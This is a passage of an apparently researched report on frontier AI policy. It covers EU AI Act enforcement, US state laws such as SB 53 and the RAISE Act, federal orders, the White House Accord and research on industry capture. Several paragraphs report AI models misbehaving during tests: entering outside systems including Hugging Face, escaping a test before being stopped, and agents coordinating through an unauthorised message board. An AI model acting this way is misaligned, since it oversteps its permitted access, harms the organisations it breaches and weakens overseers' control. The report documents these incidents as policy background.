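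A separate complaint concerned the three consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Another, Intellera, had been bought by Accenture, a partner of several large technology companies. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman.

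Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Whoever summarises the comments has influence if the chairs are too busy to read them all, but there is no published evidence that the consultants slanted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, although they may be politically problematic.

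Both sides agree that providers had meetings that others did not, but Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the plenaries, but being outnumbered there matters less to a company that also has a seat in a small workshop. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

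The effect of this access is harder to show. Google and Microsoft also sent lobbying papers to national governments, so they could have influenced the code without attending a workshop. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence and relied partly on anonymous sources, but its claim about discrimination is specific and fits the change between the drafts.

One non-profit representative said that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The third draft replaced a duty to check whether outside datasets respected copyright with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Yet after the final text appeared, CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, complained that the copyright section had "worsened", Agence Europe reported. This suggests that the chairs did not just keep making concessions,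 although a lobby group has reason to complain whatever the result.

The companies could also influence the code because it would look like a failure if they all refused to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. One civil society representative thought the drafters would give companies "enough to get them to sign". The Act limited this pressure, since a company that refused to sign would still have to comply with the duties in the Act.

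### Who signed?

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories to its AI code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. The Commission's list has since changed and includes 21 companies that accepted the whole code.

The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Google agreed to sign the code while warning that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

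Meta refused to sign the code, and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have so far not signed it. Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments a year earlier and published a safety framework, so it was not opposed to every promise about severe risks. Its refusal was the main test of the EU's approach. If the code had been only a set of voluntary commitments, Meta would now have no obligations to the EU.

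### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models in their first year. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, found the AI Office very cooperative during this period (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies pressed the EU to delay the Act. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, but began enforcing the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, on 2 August 2026.

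The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and employees can use a confidential channel to report suspected breaches (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

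The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far above the limit in California's law. The power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat, because a company that released it too early would lose the sales it had hoped to gain.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office about compliance. So informal talks still had a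 use under a binding law, but a company that stayed away could now expect a formal request, with a deadline and a warning about fines for false or incomplete answers.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen later said the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them. That goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluation but not outside evaluators. Signatories accepted the requirement for outside testing in the code. If the Commission holds Meta to the same standard, Meta could repeat the argument in the likely Microsoft paper that the Act allows internal testing. The dispute over a few lines of the code may therefore matter in an enforcement case.

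The summer's security incidents gave the Commission a more urgent subject. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations after Irregular, an outside testing partner, misconfigured the test environment. Outside testers' mistakes can create risks, which is one reason their qualifications matter.

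On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, so that it doesn't rely only on what companies tell it (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

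Bloomberg dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October, while ECO reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which would limit what they could report.

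Both companies had replied by 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not announced any fine or formal finding against either company.

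A case would raise the question of how far the Act applies inside a laboratory. The Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market, and the incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", so the Commission has grounds to argue that its powers begin before release.

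## When has dialogue in the United States led to law?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and no law that requires developers to test frontier models or report on their risks. Developers talked to both state and federal officials. In California, expert advice could quickly become law because a legislator had a bill ready and the governor was willing to sign some version of it. Federal talks have mostly produced voluntary arrangements.

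### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

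OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that frontier AI was a matter for Congress rather than a state. Anthropic asked for amendments that would drop a planned agency for frontier models and let the state sue mainly after harm had occurred. Legislators accepted several of its requests, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

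Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. The same day he asked three experts to help: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the panel was unlikely to revive it.

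### From the working group to SB 53

The experts' working group published a draft in March 2025, took comments on it, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" policy, under which developers would disclose more and outsiders would be better able to check those disclosures.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July, weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and his office said the bill built on the report.

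| Subject | The working group's advice | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers should publish more about safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers publish a report with each new model |
| Incidents | Create a system for reporting harmful events | Developers report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury |
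| Whistleblowers | Protect them, and consider covering contractors and dangerous conduct that breaks no law | Employees who work on severe risks may report a catastrophic danger without retaliation. Contractors have no such protection |
| Outside testing | Encourage it, and protect independent researchers from legal action | Developers say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
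| Coverage | Avoid relying on a single measure | The law applies above 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue over $500 million |

The law closely matches the working group's recommendations, but SB 1047 had already included a published safety protocol, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so the group didn't supply the main ideas. It helped to separate the parts of SB 1047 that Newsom could accept from those he could not, and it gave him grounds for signing a law on the same subject a year after he vetoed that bill. The Senate's AI roadmap had no comparable effect, since it was not tied to a particular bill and nobody with a veto had asked for it.

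Developers got much of what they wanted. In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. SB 53 imposes much the same duties, and Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic already published a framework, so it had to change little to comply, and the law applied the same requirement to its competitors.

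In August 2025, OpenAI instead suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators adopted a narrow version, which lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

They also removed an earlier version of SB 53's requirement for annual independent audits from 2030. Technology companies had long argued that such audits were burdensome, although there is no public proof that their objections caused the removal. The penalties are also smaller. For a first serious violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

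### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, wanted fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

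New York still went further than California in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the law creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final Act while calling for a federal law. The Act probably appealed to them partly because it resembles SB 53, and a company can comply with two nearly identical laws using much the same documents. The similarity also means the California working group indirectly influenced New York's law.

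Illinois's SB 315, sponsored by Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech, requires the audits that California had dropped, in addition to the transparency and incident reporting found in the other states' laws. In the autumn of 2026, California followed with laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Validating auditors is sensible because a company that can choose any auditor may choose a lenient one.

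By September 2026, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws thought their laws were not enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on developers to negotiate a voluntary, independently verified agreement on the pace of AI development. They said that this would not replace government action, but that the technology was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

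### The order on review before release

The federal government began to act in earnest after Anthropic warned in April 2026 about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. On 4 May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called Mythos a "wakeup call" in its response (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

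The White House had an executive order on AI ready by late May and had invited leading AI executives to attend, but abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reported that Trump cited concerns that included the length of the review of frontier models. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

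*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order's May draft with its final text. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before a developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30, so they got about four-fifths of the cut they wanted. The only other notable change added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult. Evidence of industry influence is rarely this clear, because the final text moved from the draft toward what industry had requested.

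The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
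3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its secrets.
5. The two sides choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

A developer can decline to take part, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. The NSA's threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

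Lawyers nevertheless saw the order as a possible first step towards compulsory review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but points to the institutions it creates, including the classified tests. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues thought the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

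On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow way of getting past the models' safeguards. After private negotiations, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

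Five Democratic senators described the episode in a letter of 4 August (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They asked which legal powers the administration was relying on, how a company could appeal, and whether officials had threatened export controls to make developers modify their models. They also wrote that many questions remained about the voluntary process, which the agencies had been due to finish designing three days earlier. They concluded that predictable evaluation would require a statute.

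The Commerce Department acted under export-control powers that Congress had already delegated to it, so developers cannot treat the June order as a guarantee that release is their decision alone. A company may wonder whether officials will use a compulsory power if it declines a voluntary review, which makes it hard to know how freely any company takes part.

### Why Congress has not passed a frontier AI law

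Senators from both parties proposed rules during the summer and autumn of 2026. In July Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who signed the August letter, put forward a package that included the Secure AI Act. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. Officials would then have information they could otherwise get only with a company's consent. But *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that a developer would not need the government's approval to release the model, or have to fix anything the NSA found.

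The most promising negotiation involved Senators Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee), Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) and John Thune (the Republican majority leader). Under their proposal, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The senators were also discussing whether to let the government ask federal courts to block an unsafe release, and whether to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

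Semafor reported that developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft before the public could read it. If the negotiators introduce a bill, nobody outside those conversations will be able to compare it with the earlier version, the way BGR could with the June order. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated, but that there was no agreement and the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

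That same day, Warner tried to move faster by asking the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Warner had introduced the bill with two fellow Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). There was no vote, so the failed request shows only that at least one senator was opposed.

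Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Two weeks earlier, John Kennedy of Louisiana had tried the same procedure for a bill requiring advanced models to have a "kill switch" that the company itself would control. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. He suggested a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay (News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

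Any bill that passed would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. On 14 September he said existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. After Newsom rejected a bill, he commissioned advice on what should replace it and signed the resulting bill. Trump gave Congress no comparable sign of what he might accept.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's Brockman, xAI's Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had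 both signed the voluntary commitments of 2023.

The text fits on one page. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
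3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. There is no penalty for breaking the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Business Standard noted that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit without meeting the same standard. None of the four layers involves publishing the auditor's findings. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had previously promised to.

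On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They are to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton may also allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

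CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that members of the Force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

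The Accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments were because it sets dates. In January an outsider can ask a company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor will have only a month before the board is due to review compliance. The Force's report is due around 1 February, a day after the board deadline, so it may contain little evidence of whether the system works.

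### Preparing for law or putting it off

Federal policy offers some evidence for Karnofsky's view that voluntary practice can help lead to law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) said that President Biden's 2023 executive order "built on" the promises companies had made that year. But the order was an executive act, and the next administration rescinded it without needing Congress.

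The promises were also fragile. When FedScoop asked the 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep them, only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment (FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Declining to comment doesn't mean a company has abandoned its promises, but it has less reason to keep them when the president who obtained them is leaving office.

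State law provides better evidence. Developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, California made them compulsory, and New York followed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a proposed federal law, the Great American AI Act, closely tracks state laws on published frameworks and transparency reports. Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency and incident reports from every developer above a computing threshold. Large developers would also need annual audits, and about five of the largest would have to retain a licensed outside body for continuous assessment, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Voluntary practice seems to have influenced the content of these laws and drafts, but it did not decide whether they passed, since Congress and California had access to the same frameworks.

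On the opposing account, voluntary agreements relieve the pressure for law. A president who has just announced that companies will police themselves can tell worried voters that he has dealt with the problem. On the day of the Accord, J.D. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump and the companies had little to lose from an agreement with no penalty, and might have hoped it would weaken the case for a stricter one.

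This account looks stronger than it is because the dates coincide. Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled early that morning, before the signing. Trump had dismissed the need for new powers two weeks earlier, and Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, arguing that Congress did not yet understand the technology well enough. The Accord therefore did not cause these setbacks, although private talks about it might have discouraged some Republicans from compromising. If senators cite the Accord as a reason to wait when they return to the subject, that would be much better evidence that it has delayed a law.

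The Accord leaves both possibilities open: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Companies have their own reason to want a statute authorising common standards, which is that it would protect them from antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to slow AI development, and regular meetings to set those standards could expose the signatories to more.

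### Did the summer's breaches matter more than the meetings?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Anthropic later reported four cases of its models entering outside systems, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* described a "sudden groundswell" in favour of federal intervention after OpenAI's announcement.

Ted Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after the Hugging Face breach, according to Settra (2026), in *The Framework Podcast*. The state sponsors called for an agreement on pacing after new reports on how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the Accord's promise to prevent models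 from hacking with the breaches disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The 2023 commitments included no such specific promise.

The breaches cannot, however, explain the policies that came before them. Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Trump signed the order on voluntary review in June 2026. Warner announced his July package within days of the Hugging Face breach, so he had probably been working on most of it beforehand. Crowell & Moring credit the breaches with helping to prompt the wave of state laws, but that can be true only of the later ones, most plausibly California's laws on auditors.

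Senators that autumn were responding to warnings from inside the industry as well as to the breaches. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the resignation of an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, largely motivated the bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. Coxon had said he was leaving partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later, the heads of several leading companies called for slower development.

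Senators also disagreed about which rule to adopt after the breaches. Kennedy wanted a way to turn a model off. Warner wanted safety requirements that would apply before an incident, and thought the Cruz and Klobuchar bill focused too much on reporting incidents afterwards. Each could cite the same event, because OpenAI's models had escaped a test before anyone stopped them and the public learned of it only later. The proposals senators were considering, such as audits, incident reports and access before release, had mostly come from earlier laws and negotiations.

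Those proposals gave Congress a starting point in July, but it still had not passed a frontier AI law when senators left Washington at the start of October to campaign. The breaches had made the subject urgent, but a single senator could still block a bill, and the president had said he saw no need for legislation.

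## How far does industry shape what governments conclude?

Researchers have documented most of the many ways companies can influence what officials think about AI. But the main studies do not measure how often this influence changes a rule, or whether the public is worse off when it does. Without that information, it is hard to tell ordinary persuasion from regulatory capture.

### What counts as capture

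In George Stigler's original 1971 theory, established companies capture a regulator to get more regulation, such as a costly licence that keeps new competitors out and lets existing firms charge more. Later scholars extended the idea to industries that obtain weak rules, lax enforcement or no rules at all. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use this broader meaning and count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote without industry influence, as well as good rules that companies asked for.

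Capture can happen without corruption. In information capture, companies shape what officials know, for example by withholding test results, publicising only flattering examples, or submitting more technical material than an agency can check. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's views because they move in the same circles, have friends in the industry or admire successful executives. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

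The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that showing a rule matches one group's preferences is not enough to prove capture (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). California's SB 53, for example, suited Anthropic, but independent experts had recommended much the same duties. To meet Carpenter's standard, a critic would have to show that Anthropic's influence changed the law and that a different version would have served the public better.

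The June 2026 order on voluntary review comes closer to meeting this standard, because its final text was nearer than the draft to what industry had requested. A critic would still have to show that testers need more than the 30 days the order allows.

People also disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some experts also mentioned innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty. Someone who cares most about innovation may welcome a light rule that someone else attributes to industry capture.

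### What policy experts see

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

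| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example that experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Companies warn that regulation would cost America its lead over China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners |
| Academic research | 10 | University researchers depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data |
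| Status | 7 | Executives dismiss outside experts as out of date |
| Media | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host events |

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and options policymakers consider. A company can set the agenda by publishing its own policy before a legislature writes one. Experts named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments of 2023 as examples. The experts were right about the direction of policy, since California, New York and the EU later required developers to have safety frameworks.

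Companies can also steer a debate toward technical questions. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with them on those questions to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The company knows the numbers better and can produce more of them, so the official usually loses. Groups with a stake in the decision but no engineers may have nothing to say.

Experts also described the "revolving door", through which people move between government and industry. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who had criticised the technology industry. After he became involved with the French developer Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another expert said that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, who ran the Senate's AI forums, had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft.

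Most of the experts worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none, which is the opposite of Stigler's original concern. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The former staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with both this motive and a sincere belief that every developer should take the same precautions.

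Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. They were also describing an early stage, when no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose models. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and the list of channels may have prompted some of them to mention channels they would not have raised themselves. The sample included no developers who could dispute the others' account of why companies acted as they did. The count of 15 out of 17 shows that people who watch AI policy widely believe companies set its agenda, but it does not measure how much the agenda would differ without the companies.

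### What news reports record

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied reported conduct rather than expert opinion. They listed 27 patterns, which they call mechanisms of capture, and then searched 100 news articles for them. The patterns include lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials, ignoring existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers and exaggerating what a product can do.

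Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods, one covering both the Bletchley Park summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, one covering the Seoul summit, and one covering the Paris summit. Birhane and colleagues sampled these 75 from the 181 reports that remained after they filtered more than 24,000 search results by outlet and title.

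They found 249 instances, 170 of them in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles contained none. Reports from around the Paris summit averaged about three patterns each, compared with two in the earlier periods. That fits the change in the summits, since governments turned from safety towards investment in Paris.

Labelling the articles required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately, and at first they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21. They agreed on at least one pattern for another 44 and on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that either of them thought lacked sufficient evidence. This makes the final list more careful, but a team with a different view of the industry might have chosen different labels.

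Many of the instances would also fail the two conditions that Wei and colleagues set. An article about a company accused of violating copyright counts towards the total, although breaking a rule is different from influencing what it says. A private meeting counts even if the official ignored everything the company asked for. The total of 249 therefore does not measure how many decisions were captured, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers added that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens losing influence.

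Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared with each other but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The researchers had probably shared those articles because they dealt with corporate influence, whereas a news agency reports the day's events, and lobbying mostly happens in private. In 13 of the 17 interviews in the earlier study, interviewees named advocacy as important, so the low figure for Reuters is probably due more to journalists not seeing lobbying than to companies rarely doing it.

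Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that appeared alongside these patterns. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about "red tape" appeared in 15. Companies have an interest in both arguments, but some regulation does stifle innovation, so a reader still has to judge each claim on its merits.

### What companies put in writing

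American agencies often ask the public for written comments before adopting a rule or publishing guidance. The comments go into a public file called a docket, which lets researchers compare what each side submitted. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets on AI at ten federal agencies. They analysed 2,664 of these after removing comments shorter than two pages and the near-identical letters that campaigns generate.

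They used an AI model to extract every source that a comment cited, and checked its output against about 100 hand-labelled documents. They then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length. The last column below shows each group's ratio multiplied by the estimate of about four citations for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
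|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected number of citations by about 2.4, so a business would have to write twice as much as a university to cite as many sources. The difference was greatest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses.

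These results are evidence against one version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical literature that nobody else can match. At least in public comments, other groups supply more of this literature than companies do. Trade associations complicate this conclusion because they often represent the same companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the formal argument to their associations.

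Some commenters, both inside and outside industry, relied heavily on their own work. Just over half (55%) of all citations to a commenter's own organisation came from 38 organisations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

Counting citations also misses the information that gives developers their main advantage, such as unpublished tests of their own models. A company that describes such a test has nothing to cite, but it may inform the agency more than ten journal articles would. The business category also includes every company that commented, many of which only use AI, so its averages may not describe the few companies that train frontier models.

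Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of the dockets have not produced one. They report that early research on other subjects found little sign that business dominated rulemaking, but later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments to reject them, partly to protect themselves in court, so an agency's reply to a company is weak evidence that the company changed the rule.

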